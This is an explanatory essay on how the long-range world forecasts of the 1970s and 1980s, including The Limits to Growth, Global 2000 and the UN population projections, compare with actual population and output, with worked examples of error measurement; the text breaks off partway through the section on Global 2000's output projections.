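# How the long-range world forecasts of the 1970s and 1980s turned out, and what they teach about forecasting transformative change

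## The forecasts and how a forecast is checked

Long-range world forecasts estimate, decades ahead, how many people the world will hold, how much they will produce, and whether food, minerals and energy will keep up with them. The best-known were published between 1972 and 1984. Their sponsors included the United Nations, the US government, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a body of mostly rich industrial countries), the Club of Rome (an informal association of businessmen, scientists and civil servants) and the Hudson Institute (an American policy research organisation). Several took 2000 as their target year, so readers can now compare the figures with what happened. A fair comparison has to allow for two things: the authors differed in what they claimed for their figures, and a small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in the level after a few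 decades.

### Why the 1970s

*Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), a review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), dates the US government's first formal forecasting to 1929, when President Hoover set up a committee on social trends. After the Second World War, economists added econometrics (the statistical estimation of economic relationships) and input-output analysis (tables of what each industry buys from every other). The post-war boom produced steep, fairly regular growth curves. Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener extended these curves in *The Year 2000*, which OTA ranks as the most influential forecast before 1970. They expected economic trends to continue more or less smoothly for at least thirty years.

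Other people found the same curves alarming. Paul and Anne Ehrlich argued in several popular books that the world already had more people than its ecology could support. In 1969 U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, warned that governments had perhaps ten years left to start controlling the arms race, environmental decline and the "population explosion". *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) opens its introduction with his warning. The 1973 oil embargo then made it seem that scarcity had already arrived, and after oil prices jumped again in 1979, forecasters revised their energy figures.

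Computing had meanwhile become cheap enough for a small team to model the whole world. OTA's chapter *Major Global Modeling Studies* says Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed and documented a first world model of 40 equations within three weeks in the summer of 1970. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, had about 200 equations. The World Integrated Model followed in 1974, and its builders claimed it had more than 100,000.

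### The documents

Many of these documents were replies to earlier ones, and the argument began with *The Limits to Growth*. The Club of Rome commissioned it from a team at MIT under Dennis Meadows, and the Volkswagen Foundation funded it with a $250,000 grant. Meadows and colleagues modeled population, farm output, industrial output, natural resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, to see how they affect one another and whether growth could continue. The Club also wanted to win over the public and its leaders. One critic quoted in *Major Global Modeling Studies* thought the Club had simply "hit on the idea of using a computer to advertise their cause".

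The Hudson Institute took the opposite view. Its *Hudson Standard World #1* (1974) set out the institute's reference picture of the future, following the "surprise-free" scenario that Kahn and Wiener developed in the 1960s. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), Kahn, William Brown and Leon Martel went further and argued directly against limiting growth. They looked as far ahead as 2176 and expected growth to slow on its own, with a high standard of living for nearly everyone. *World Economic Development* (1979) applied that long view to the nearer problems of rich and developing economies. Kahn says openly in *Introduction to World Economic Development* that the book argues for rapid growth, industrialisation in the Third World and advanced technology.

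Poorer countries had their own objection to the Club of Rome, because a halt to growth would have kept them poor. In late 1972 a UN planning agency commissioned a model from the economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics the following year. Leontief, Anne Carter and Peter Petri published the results, with projections to 2000, as *The Future of the World Economy* (1977). Their task was to find out whether shortages of minerals, farmland or clean air would stop developing countries from reaching the growth targets the UN had set for them.

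The rich countries also commissioned a study, the OECD's Interfutures project, led by the French economist Jacques Lesourne. Its 1979 report, *Facing the Future*, set out several alternative paths for the world economy to the end of the century, so that member governments could see how their choices and their relations with developing countries might change the outcome.

The largest official effort began in May 1977, when President Carter asked the Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department for a one-year study of population, resources and the environment to the end of the century. It took three years. The study team assembled the result, *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (Barney, 1980), from separate projections that federal agencies were already making. The economist Julian Simon and Kahn responded with *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), a collection of papers by specialists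 who covered much the same ground, often with the same target year, and reached far more optimistic conclusions.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A scenario is one of several possible futures that an author works out from different assumptions, without claiming that it is the most likely.

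The three are easy to tell apart in principle. A demographer who calculates what the population will be if women keep having a certain number of children can get the arithmetic wrong, but can hardly be wrong about the world. The distinction becomes harder to draw when the author chose the assumption because it seemed the most likely, or when the reader ignores the "if".

*Global 2000* offered conditional projections, but Carter had in effect requested a forecast, and some readers took it as one. Barney wrote that the projections "do not predict what will occur". They showed what was likely to develop if policies, institutions and the pace of technical advance stayed as they were, and if no war or other great disruption broke out. Carter, however, had asked for the "probable changes" in the world and wanted the study to serve as the foundation of longer-term planning. In the press comments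 at the front of the 1991 reissue, *Time* called it a "forecast". John Oakes of *The New York Times* insisted that it was "not a prediction but a projection", but he also called it conservative, which implies that he expected things to turn out at least that badly.

Marion Clawson reviewed the report early in Ronald Reagan's presidency in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. He thought the distinction between projections and forecasts was "mostly semantic". If an analyst chooses assumptions because they seem reasonable, he argued, the projection will differ little from what the same analyst would forecast. He also noted that the report itself called some of its projections forecasts, and he expected many readers, perhaps most, to treat the figures as forecasts however the terms were defined. Henry Reuss, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on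 international economics, did so when he told the public that the report documented a world twenty years off that was "desolate and dying".

Clawson thought it always unrealistic to hold policy constant, because governments change policies that produce bad results. His point is strong for *Global 2000*, though the agencies applied the report's stated condition of constant policy only loosely. Their population figures allowed for a wide extension of family planning. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, their energy figures assumed that every country would bring its power plants and other energy facilities up to US pollution standards by 1985.

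*The Limits to Growth* is a harder case. Wikipedia's article on the book quotes Meadows and colleagues as saying that their model runs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word", since the runs indicated tendencies of the system and not dated values. Yet the first conclusion in their introduction is that, if present trends continue, the "most probable result" will be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. This is a conditional forecast, so how much it claims about the real world depends on how likely those trends were to continue. The modellers meant the trend runs as warnings. They thought the trends were unlikely to continue, which their readers mostly missed. OTA's list of findings that almost all global modellers would agree with includes the statement that the continuation of current trends is "not a likely future course".

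Kahn, by contrast, had written in *The Next 200 Years* that in 200 years human beings would almost everywhere be "numerous, rich, and in control of the forces of nature". In 1979 he openly called this a prediction, "barring (an essential caveat) bad luck or bad management". This is more forthright than anything in *Global 2000*, but the caveat could excuse almost any failure.

He also raised a difficulty that affects every document here. A forecast can help bring about what it predicts by raising morale, or help prevent it by frightening people into action. Barney hoped for the second effect and said that greater awareness of the trends might change them. If fertility fell faster than the report projected because governments acted on warnings of this kind, the error would partly reflect the success of those warnings. We can't test this directly, because we can't observe the 1980s without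 the report.

A workable rule is to grade each study's central run as a forecast, since planners and the press used it as one, and then to check separately whether its stated conditions held. A miss caused by a war or a change of policy is an error in the conditions, while a miss that occurred even though the conditions held is an error in the model or its data.

### Extending trends and working back from goals

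The rule has one exception, for published figures that were never estimates of the future. OTA compared five global models and found three predictive styles among them. The table below gives the dates, horizons, regions and numbers of scenarios from its review.

| Model | Date | Runs to | Regions | Scenarios | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World3 (*The Limits to Growth*) | 1972 | 2100 | 1 | 11 | extends trends |
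| World Integrated Model | 1974 | 2025 | 10, later 14 | 17 | tests policies |
| Latin American World Model | 1976 | 2060 | 4, later 15 | 7 | works back from goals |
| UN Input-Output World Model (Leontief) | 1977 | 2000 | 15 | 13 | works back from goals |
| *Global 2000* | 1980 | 2000 | 5 to 28 | 12 | extends trends |

The World Integrated Model was the Club of Rome's second model. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel designed it so that officials could test policies. By 1982 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were developing a version for their long-range strategic appraisal. The Fundación Bariloche in Argentina built the Latin American model to show that every region could meet its people's basic needs, mostly from its own resources. The team had the computer allocate labour and capital to maximise life expectancy. They assumed that all countries would follow the best policies after 1980, though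 nobody on the team expected this to happen.

Leontief's study shows most clearly how a goal can look like a forecast. *Major Global Modeling Studies* describes the steps. The team first continued past trends, and the gap in income per head between rich and poor countries grew. They then put in the UN's minimum growth targets, and the ratio stayed at 12 to 1. Four more runs, with more favourable assumptions about resources, aid, trade deficits and farm investment, still did not narrow the gap as much as the UN wanted. So in the last two scenarios, C and X, the team specified a gap roughly half as wide by 2000 and solved the equations for the growth that would produce it. The result was about 7% a year in the developing countries. Because that figure is the growth the goal required, slower growth would mean that the developing countries had missed the UN's goal, not that Leontief had made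 a forecasting error. In 1980 he himself doubted that anyone could carry out a related plan, under which the rich countries would lend the poor ones enormous sums.

OTA classified whole models, which is a little too coarse for checking forecasts. Each run has to be classified separately, because one model can include runs of different kinds. Leontief's first scenario did extend trends, and Meadows and colleagues worked backwards from a desired outcome to find the policies that would give a stable world.

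### Measuring the error

In 1982 OTA remarked that modellers had no generally accepted tests of a model's realism. Now that the target dates have passed, we can test a model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Four terms are enough to describe this test.

Lead time is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it is about. *Global 2000* came out in 1980, so its figures for 2000 had a lead time of 20 years. But the agencies made their first projections in 1977, starting from 1975 data, so any error in the growth rates had 25 years to build up.

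Level error is the percentage by which the forecast quantity missed the actual quantity at the target date. Growth error is the difference between forecast and actual average growth per year. If forecast and outcome start from the same figure, one follows from the other. With forecast growth *f*, actual growth *a* and *T* years of growth,

level error = ((1 + *f*) / (1 + *a*))^*T* − 1

If a forecaster expects output to grow by 3.6% a year, about the rate in *Global 2000*, and it actually grows by 3.0%, the error of 0.6 percentage points compounds. After 25 years, forecast output is 2.42 times its starting level and actual output is 2.09 times, so the forecast is about 16% too high. The same growth error makes the forecast about 6% too high after 10 years, 34% after 50 and 79% after a century. Over short periods, multiplying the growth error by the number of years gives nearly the same result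 (0.6 × 25 = 15%).

A level error therefore means little without the lead time, because missing by 16% over 25 years is better than missing by 16% over five.

The level error can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. In the example, output was already large in the starting year, so it was bound to be large at the end. The forecast increase from the starting year was 142% and the actual increase was 109%, so the forecast increase was 30% too big. Clawson made the same comparison between two population projections that *Global 2000* had obtained for the year 2000. They differed by about 8% in total population, but by 17% in growth after 1980.

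A population forecast can also be wrong because its starting figure was wrong. OTA noted that estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 14%, and that estimates of Nigeria's ranged from 65 million to 85 million. A demographer could forecast Nigeria's growth rate exactly and still be far off on its total population. These errors tend to cancel out in a world total, but much less so in the total for a single country. For countries with poor statistics, the error in forecast growth is usually a fairer measure than the error in forecast population.

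These numbers alone don't show whether the forecaster had any skill. To show skill, a forecast must beat a baseline forecast, which is a simple rule such as continuing the last trend. If output had grown by 4.5% a year before the forecast, continuing that trend would give a growth error of 1.5 points and a level about 44% too high after 25 years, and the forecaster who said 3.6% would clearly have done better. If the earlier trend had been 3.1%, the same forecast would have done worse than the baseline. The result also depends on the period used for the baseline, since the trend of the last five years may differ a good deal from the trend of the last twenty-five. A checker who picks the period after seeing the outcome can therefore make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

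### Prices and currencies

Output is harder to measure than population, which is a count of people. Output includes things as different as rice, steel, haircuts and hospital care, which can only be added together using their prices. Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of all goods and services the world produces in a year.

Prices rise over time, so the total value of output would grow even if production stayed the same. To correct for this, statisticians value every year's output at the prices of a single year, called constant prices. Barney gives all output figures in 1975 dollars. Comparing them with a figure for 2000 in 2000 dollars would show a large but meaningless error, because prices rose between those years.

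The second problem is adding up the output of countries that use different currencies. The forecasts of the 1970s generally converted everything into dollars at market exchange rates, the rates at which banks trade currencies. Those rates chiefly reflect goods and money that cross borders. A haircut does not cross borders, and a similar one costs far fewer dollars in a poor country than in a rich one, so market rates understate how much poor countries produce. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing similar goods at similar prices everywhere. In a footnote, Barney conceded that on a purchasing-power basis the gap between rich and poor countries would in some cases shrink by about half.

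The choice between market exchange rates and PPP also changes the measured growth rate of the world as a whole. For example, if a rich region produces 80 units and grows by 3% a year, and a poor region produces 20 units at market rates and grows by 5%, together they grow by 3.4% in the first year. If PPP doubles the measured output of the poor region to 40, the faster-growing region has more weight in the total, and first-year growth is almost 3.7%. After 25 years, world output has grown by about 135% on the market-rate measure and about 152% on the PPP measure, although actual production is the same in both cases. Checking a market-rate forecast against a PPP series can therefore make an accurate forecast look too low, or an overestimate look accurate.

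## World population: how it was projected and how close the figures came

Population is the easiest of the forecast quantities to check. In the table below, all the forecasts from 1973 onward of the world total for 2000 were within about 3% of the current estimate. Some of the reasons for this accuracy had little to do with foresight. Many of the people alive in 2000 had already been born when the forecasters wrote, and large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

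### The cohort-component method

Almost all official forecasters used the cohort-component method. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, outlines how UN demographers apply it. They start with the number of males and females in each five-year age group in a country. They apply assumed death rates to find how many people in each group will survive the next five years, and move the survivors up one group. They apply assumed birth rates to the women of childbearing age, and the babies who survive become the new youngest group. Then they adjust for net migration and repeat the process until they reach the target year. They add up the country totals to get the world total.

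A small example with 20-year age groups shows how this works. An imaginary country has 100 million people, half of them under 20, and no migration. In each 20-year step, everyone under 20 survives into the next age group, as do 90% of people aged 20–39 and two-thirds of those aged 40–59. Nobody lives past 80. Couples used to have large families, but from the start of the projection they have two children each. The number of people under 20 at the end of each step then equals the average number of people aged 20–39 during that step.

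| Age group | Start | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 50 | 40 | 45 | 42.5 |
| 20–39 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 40–59 | 15 | 27 | 45 | 36 |
| 60–79 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Total (millions) | 100 | 127 | 148 | 153.5 |

In the first step, the 50 million people under 20 become 50 million aged 20–39, the 30 million aged 20–39 become 27 million aged 40–59, and the 15 million aged 40–59 become 10 million aged 60–79. The 20–39 group grows from 30 to 50 million and so averages 40 million over the step, which gives 40 million children.

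The population grows by more than half, even though couples have only enough children to replace themselves from the first day. Demographers call this population momentum. It happens because the large generation of children grows up and has children of its own, while the generation that is dying is small. Growth stops only when the age groups have evened out, which takes about 60 years in this example.

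Momentum makes population easier to forecast than most quantities. In an illustrative population that reaches 127 million after 20 years, 87 million of those people were already alive at the start, so the forecaster has to estimate only how many of them will die. The advantage shrinks with lead time, and after 40 years the people alive at the start make up only 63 million of the 148 million. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), the US National Research Council's review of world population forecasting, gives a real example from the World Bank's 1998 projections, in which about half of the people then alive would still be living in 2050 and would make up a third of the population.

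The same example shows what happens if the forecaster gets fertility wrong. Suppose each couple actually has 1.5 children. After 20 years there are 117 million people, so the forecast of 127 million is about 9% too high. The whole error is in the youngest group, which the forecaster made a third too large. After 40 years there are 123 million people and the forecast is 20% too high, because it now also includes the children of people who were never born.

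The steps are arithmetic, and the forecasting lies in choosing the rates. World3 calculated births and deaths inside the model, but UN demographers chose the rates for each country, usually with four fertility assumptions (high, medium, low and constant) and only one for mortality. Most users took the medium variant as the best guess, and Keilman used it to judge the UN's accuracy.

### The forecasts for 2000

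Nobody knows exactly how many people were alive in 2000. Countries hold censuses in different years, some go decades without one, and some censuses miss many people. UN demographers fill the gaps and revise past figures as new data arrive. The National Research Council counted 17 changes to the estimate of the world's 1950 population in UN yearbooks published between 1951 and 1996, 13 of them upward. In one large change, according to Keilman, the UN had to add 100 million people to its base figure for China after the country's 1953 census. Nigeria's 1991 census, by contrast, found 88 million people where demographers had expected 123 million.

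The council checked old forecasts against the UN's 1998 revision, which was issued that November and projected 6.06 billion people for 2000. The UN's latest revision, from 2024, puts the 2000 population at about 6.17 billion, nearly 2% higher. It draws on more evidence. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the 2024 revision used 1,910 censuses, 79 more than the 2022 revision.

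The table compares the forecasts with both figures. In most rows, the forecast population is calculated from the percentage error the council published. The last column is rounded to whole percentages because the data don't justify more precision.

| Forecast | Population in 2000 (billions) | Error against 1998 revision | Error against 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1958 | 6.28 | +3.6% | +2% |
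| UN, 1968 | about 6.5 | +7% | +5% |
| UN, 1973 | 6.26 | +3.3% | +1% |
| UN, 1980 | 6.13 | +1.1% | −1% |
| *Global 2000*, 1980 | 6.35 | +4.8% | +3% |
| World Bank, 1983 | 6.19 | +2.2% | 0% |
| UN, 1984 | 6.13 | +1.1% | −1% |
| World Bank, 1988 | 6.21 | +2.5% | +1% |
| World Bank, 1990 | 6.20 | +2.3% | 0% |
| UN, 1994 | 6.16 | +1.7% | 0% |

The council found that every UN forecast since 1958 had been too high, by an average of 2.8%. *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, by Bulatao, who co-edited the council's review, gives the review's result as an average error of 2.6% across 11 forecasts. Measured against the 2024 revision, the average error in the table falls from about 3% to about 1.4%, and two of the forecasts turn out slightly too low. The UN forecasts of 1958, 1968 and 1973 are still too high, as is *Global 2000*, but the later ones no longer show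 a clear tendency in either direction.

The revision also weakens the council's finding that some later forecasts were no more accurate than earlier ones. By the council's measure, the UN forecasts of 1980 and 1984 were closer than the World Bank's of 1988 and 1990, although the Bank had several more years of data. The council warned against comparing agencies, because they may have disagreed about past populations as well as future ones, but the Bank's own 1990 forecast was also no better than its 1983 one. The council attributed this to a sudden fall in fertility around 1990 that none of these forecasters foresaw. Against the 2024 figure, all of these forecasts are within about 1%, which is too close to show which was better.

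*Global 2000* projected 6.35 billion people for 2000, which was less accurate than the UN's projection of 6.26 billion. The UN had published that figure in 1977, as part of its 1973 assessment, while the agencies were making their first projections for the report. *Global 2000* overestimated the increase from 1975, when the population was about 4.1 billion, by about 9%. Its second projection, by demographers at the University of Chicago, was about 5.9 billion because they expected family planning to reduce fertility faster. That was 4 or 5% below the actual population, which fell between the report's two projections, somewhat closer to the higher one.

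An accurate total can also hide a poor forecast of growth. The UN's 1973 assessment started from a 1970 population that was 2.3% below the council's estimate. It then assumed growth that was too fast, so its total was almost exactly right for 1990 but 3.3% too high for 2000. Had it started from the correct figure, the same growth would have made its total for 2000 almost 6% too high.

### How large errors cancelled out

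The same demographers did much worse for individual countries. The National Research Council examined nine sets of projections that the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994. Thirty years ahead, the average country projection was 17% too high or too low, and one in ten was off by at least 40%. Errors were largest for small countries. Over 20 years, projections missed by an average of 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and 4% for those with more than 100 million.

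World totals were more accurate than country totals partly because migration cannot change them. For a single country, migration was often the hardest thing to forecast. Forecasters got even the direction of net migration wrong in 38% of cases, and wars in Lebanon and Liberia and the invasion of Kuwait moved large numbers of people within a few years. But every person who leaves one country arrives in another, so these errors cancel out in the world total. The rest of the improvement came because projections that were too high for some countries offset projections that were too low for others. Bulatao found that about half of the world error in a typical forecast came from six countries, the three with the largest errors in each direction. China, India, Nigeria and the United States were especially important.

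Errors also cancelled out within countries. Forecasters tended to expect both too many births and too many deaths. Bulatao suggests that both may have fallen because economic and social development was faster than they expected. For the typical country projection, the errors in starting population, births, deaths and migration added up to 13% when he didn't let them offset one another, and 7% when he did.

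The UN's 1958 forecast came within 4% of the world's population in 2000, but it deserves much less credit than that suggests. Keilman's comparison with what happened up to 1990 shows that both of its main assumptions were badly wrong. It overestimated deaths by an average of about 7 a year for every 1,000 people, and births by between 5 and 6. The two errors very nearly cancelled out in the average growth rate, so nobody could have detected them from the total alone.

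Errors by age group show more clearly which assumptions failed. Fertility errors appear first among children and mortality errors among old people, while the number of working-age adults depends mostly on people already alive. For Europe and North America, the council found that UN projections 15 years ahead had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over. Errors for people aged 15 to 64 in the major world regions stayed within about 2%. The forecasts would have been much less useful to a government planning primary schools or pensions than the accuracy of the world total implies.

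Poor starting data caused a large part of the remaining error. In the council's analysis, errors in the initial population alone explained 55% of the variation in error between countries for projections five years ahead. This share fell to 12% after 25 or 30 years, because errors in the fertility assumptions had more time to build up. Keilman found the same problem in the age structure. In Africa and Asia, most of the error came from the starting data. When he subtracted that part, the African errors almost disappeared, and the Asian errors for people over 40 fell by more than half. In Europe and North America, where governments counted people well, the errors came from the assumptions.

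The most damaging of these assumptions was that fertility would fall slowly. Birth rates in Europe, North America and Latin America started to drop sharply in the mid-1960s, just as UN demographers were preparing the 1968 forecast, the worst in the table. Keilman traces much of its error to India, where annual growth between 1965 and 1980 was about 0.4 percentage points lower than projected. The UN's 1973 forecast did not allow for the fall in China's fertility, which by the council's estimate accounted for almost 60% of the world decline between the late 1960s and the early 1970s.

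Fertility again fell faster than expected around 1990. China, Bangladesh, India and Russia accounted for nearly two-thirds of the decline, and all the forecasts that the council examined missed the change. The council also found that country errors were cancelling out less than before because more of them were in the same direction, although the average country projection was not getting worse. World totals had been accurate partly because overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others, which does not happen when many countries change in the same unexpected way at once.

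### Simple and complex methods

If the error in the world total was small largely because of momentum and cancellation, a much simpler method might have done just as well. The statistician Michael Stoto tested this in *The Accuracy of Population Projections* (1983). To estimate how wide a margin of error new projections should carry, he measured the growth errors of past projections by the US Census Bureau and the UN. This measure let him compare forecasts for populations of different sizes and with different lead times. He found that simple techniques had projected total population more accurately than complex ones.

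The National Research Council later ran a similar test and got a different result. It assumed that each country's growth rate over the previous five years would continue. The comparison below corrects the official projections for errors in the starting population, to be fair to both methods.

| Lead time | Average country error, growth rate held constant | Average country error, official projections |
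|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 10 years | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| 20 years | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| 30 years | 22.6% | 15.6% |

Over five or ten years, simply continuing each country's growth rate did almost as well as the official projections. After 20 years, the official projections had about a third less error. The difference was much larger for the world total, where the 20-year error was roughly 8% for the simple rule and 0.9% for the official projections.

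The different periods probably explain much of the disagreement. The UN projections that Stoto studied dated from the 1950s and 1960s, before the great slowdown in world population growth. Those the council studied dated from the 1970s onward, when growth was slowing, so a constant rate produced too many people in most countries and the errors added up. This suggests that the demographers' skill lay in knowing that fertility would keep falling and that the growth rate would fall with it, even though they misjudged the speed. They needed a method that separates births from deaths to project that decline, but hardly needed one to project the total population ten years ahead.

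Further complexity did not help. In 1984 the economist David Wheeler published projections for eight large developing countries from a system of simultaneous equations. Another researcher argued that they were more accurate than the UN's 1978 forecast. The council found that Wheeler's forecasts were less prone to be too high but that their typical error was no smaller, though eight countries are too few to show which method is more accurate.

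### The peak and what comes after it

The studies of the 1970s also made claims about the population long after 2000, when momentum is of little use for forecasting. The growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, shortly after a 1960 formula had projected an infinite population in 2026. Kahn, Brown and Martel thought in 1976 that the rate was around its peak and would keep falling. They were right about the direction but dated the peak a few years too late. *Global 2000* expected the rate to fall only slightly, from 1.8% a year to 1.7% by 2000, but it fell to between 1.3% and 1.4%.

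This error is far more serious than the 3% miss in the total, because all later totals depend on the growth rate. Barney's report calculated that, if the fertility and mortality rates it projected for 2000 continued, the world would have 10 billion people by 2030 and nearly 30 billion before the end of the twenty-first century. This was only a projection, but its starting growth rate was wrong. The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024, and the United Nations (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion at the end of the century.

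The Hudson Institute expected 15 billion people in 2176, give or take a factor of two, or between 7.5 and 30 billion. Almost any plausible future falls within that range, and the central figure now looks about 50% too high. A 1981 UN projection that the population would level off at about 10.5 billion around 2110 looks much more accurate. Most forecasters of that period thought the population would rise to a ceiling and stay there, as it does when couples settle at two children each, but demographers now expect it to peak and then fall.

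The UN's population projection for 2100 has fallen by 700 million, or 6%, in a decade, which is more than the error in most of the forecasts for 2000. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN now gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from 30% a decade earlier.

Some researchers think the UN's projections are still too high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University studied 236 countries and territories from 1950 onward. They found falling fertility in 219 of them and no sign that it was stabilising in any, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*. If the trend continues, they calculate, the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some 30 years earlier than the UN projects. The consultancy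 Wood Mackenzie gives a possible peak of 8.9 billion by 2053 in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The US Census Bureau projects 10.23 billion for 2060, more than a billion above both of these peaks, according to an Axios report relayed by RZN.info (2026).

Most of this disagreement depends on whether fertility will stop falling, and where. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that in 2026 world fertility is probably below replacement, the level at which each generation replaces itself, for the first time in history. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, quoted in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, puts it at about 2.2 children per woman, down from four in the mid-1970s. Replacement is about 2.1 where almost all girls survive to adulthood, and somewhat higher where more of them die young. The two positions therefore differ by only a small fraction of a child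 per woman, too little to measure reliably in countries that don't register all births. As of late 2026, it is plausible but unproven that world fertility has fallen below replacement.

The evidence is firmer for single countries. The UN's 2024 revision projected about 1.046 million births in Türkiye for 2026. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, compared this with the 895,374 births in the country's own register for 2025. Unless births recover, the projection is about 17% too high only two years after publication. An error in one country doesn't show that the world total is wrong, because errors in different countries may cancel out. But the decline in fertility is now widespread. A US Census Bureau report summarised by Андрійко, in *Демографічний обвал*, found that over 71% of people lived in countries with fertility at or below about 2.1 children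 per woman in 2023, up from about 45% in 2013. If the UN has assumed too high a fertility rate in most of these countries, the errors will add up, as they did in the 1990s.

The record since the 1960s gives some support to the lower projections, because demographers have more often expected too many births than too few. But it does not show that the decline will continue at its present pace for 30 years. Assuming that it will is similar to assuming a constant growth rate. The upward revision of the 2000 population is another reason for caution, since later censuses may count people missing from today's registers.

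Population momentum limits how far either side can be wrong over the next few decades. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research group, expects 9.6 billion people in 2050. BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* reports that the bureau counts 121 countries and territories with fertility at or below replacement, and projects that 58 of them will still have more people in 2050 than now. In India, Mexico, Nepal and the Philippines, about a quarter of the population is under 15, and most of those children will reach childbearing age before 2050. Even in the lowest of these projections, the world's population grows until the early 2050s. Annual births will show which fertility assumptions were closer much sooner than the total population will.

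## World output: how it was projected and how far it missed

The main studies of the 1970s overestimated world output in 2000 by anything from about 10% to more than 80%. World output is population multiplied by output per head, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. The studies came close on population growth but expected output per head to grow too fast. Population was much easier to forecast than output, because most of the adults of 2000 were already alive when the studies came out.

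### Which past to extend

Forecasters usually took the growth rate of recent decades and adjusted it for changes they expected. In an essay on forecasting methods published by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls simple extrapolation and historical comparison the two most basic methods. He thought journalists who used extrapolation had often done better than skilled scientists and engineers. The hard part is choosing which period to extend. He imagines a country that has grown by 2% a year for a long time but by 6% in the last ten years. After another 25 years, output would be 1.6 times its starting level at 2% and 4.3 times at 6%. At 4%, the midpoint, it would be 2.7 times.

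Kahn advised choosing the period by looking at the causes of growth. An analyst should rely on the older figures if growth sped up for special reasons that no longer apply, and on the recent ones if the country has changed fundamentally. He admitted that an analyst can usually find a reason for choosing either period, but he thought the reason often turned out to be a good one.

In the 1970s the whole world was in the position of Kahn's imaginary country. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Economic Growth* (1980) put world growth between 1948 and 1973 at 5% a year, an all-time record. *The Planetary Product in 1980*, one man's survey of world output for the US government, gives 4.8% for the 1950s, 5.2% from 1960 to 1973 and 3.3% from 1973 to 1980. Growth was much slower over longer periods. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates give an average of about 2.9% a year from 1900 to 1975,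 a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression. HumanProgress puts growth between 1500 and 1820 at only 0.3% a year.

Forecasters did not even know the recent trend precisely. Fontela Montes (2007), in a history of Leontief's world model, gives average growth in the 1950s and 1960s as 4.5%, half a percentage point below the Commonwealth Secretariat's figure for almost the same years. Over 25 years, a half-point difference in annual growth changes the level of output by about 13%.

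### *Hudson Standard World #1*

In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) expected the boom to speed up. Output had grown by 5% a year from 1950 to 1970, and they thought growth might reach 6% in the next decade before declining over a century or two. They expected affluence and city life to cause the decline, not shortages or pollution. They published these figures in September 1974, after the oil embargo.

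| | 1974 | 1985 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output (trillions of 1974 dollars) | about 5 | about 10 | 15–20 |
| Output per head (1974 dollars) | 1,250 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

Kahn and Martel did not state the 1974 total, which is their output per head multiplied by the 4 billion people then alive. Their figures do not fit together well. Doubling output in 11 years takes growth of 6.5% a year, more than the 6% they gave as an upper limit. Output of $10 trillion at $1,800 a head implies 5.6 billion people in 1985, when there were about 4.9 billion. For 2000, the lower figure of $15 trillion would mean only 5 billion people at $3,000 each, so the per-head forecast belongs with the top of the range.

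World output grew by about 3% a year from 1974 to 2000. At that rate, Kahn and Martel's starting figure of $5 trillion would have grown to $10.8 trillion, so their range for 2000 was 39% to 85% too high. The world reached the output they expected for 1985 only in the late 1990s. Output per head would have been about $1,750 in 2000, below their figure for 1985. Population explains very little of the error. In the $20 trillion case, their implied population was 8% too high and their output per head was 71% too high.

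A later comparison also suggests that Kahn and Martel's forecast was too high. According to Liu and McKibbin's *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (2025), world output per head has roughly tripled since 1960. It had already risen by about half by 1973, if we subtract population growth of 2% from the growth rates in *The Planetary Product in 1980*. It has therefore roughly doubled in the half-century since, which would bring Kahn and Martel's $1,250 to about $2,500, still below the $3,000 they expected in 2000.

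They said that their outline was "not a prediction of the future", and that an extreme depression or extended recession could upset it. But they also wrote that they would be much less surprised to see events follow the outline than depart from it, so it is fair to grade it as a forecast. The recessions of 1974–75 and the early 1980s were severe, but they do not excuse the miss, because growth averaged less than 5% a year in the recoveries too.

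### *Global 2000*

*Global 2000* projected that world economic growth would slow from 4.1% a year between 1975 and 1985 to 3.3% a year between 1985 and 2000 (tables in Barney). At those rates, world output would rise from $6.0 trillion in 1975 to $14.7 trillion in 2000, in 1975 dollars. Growth would average 3.6% a year, with 1.8% from population and 1.8% from output per head. The agencies that made the projections used computer simulations to project growth for groups of countries and gave every country in a group the same rate, so South Korea and the Philippines both had 5.6% a year until 1985 and 4.4% after that. The agencies then divided projected output by a separate population projection to get output per head.

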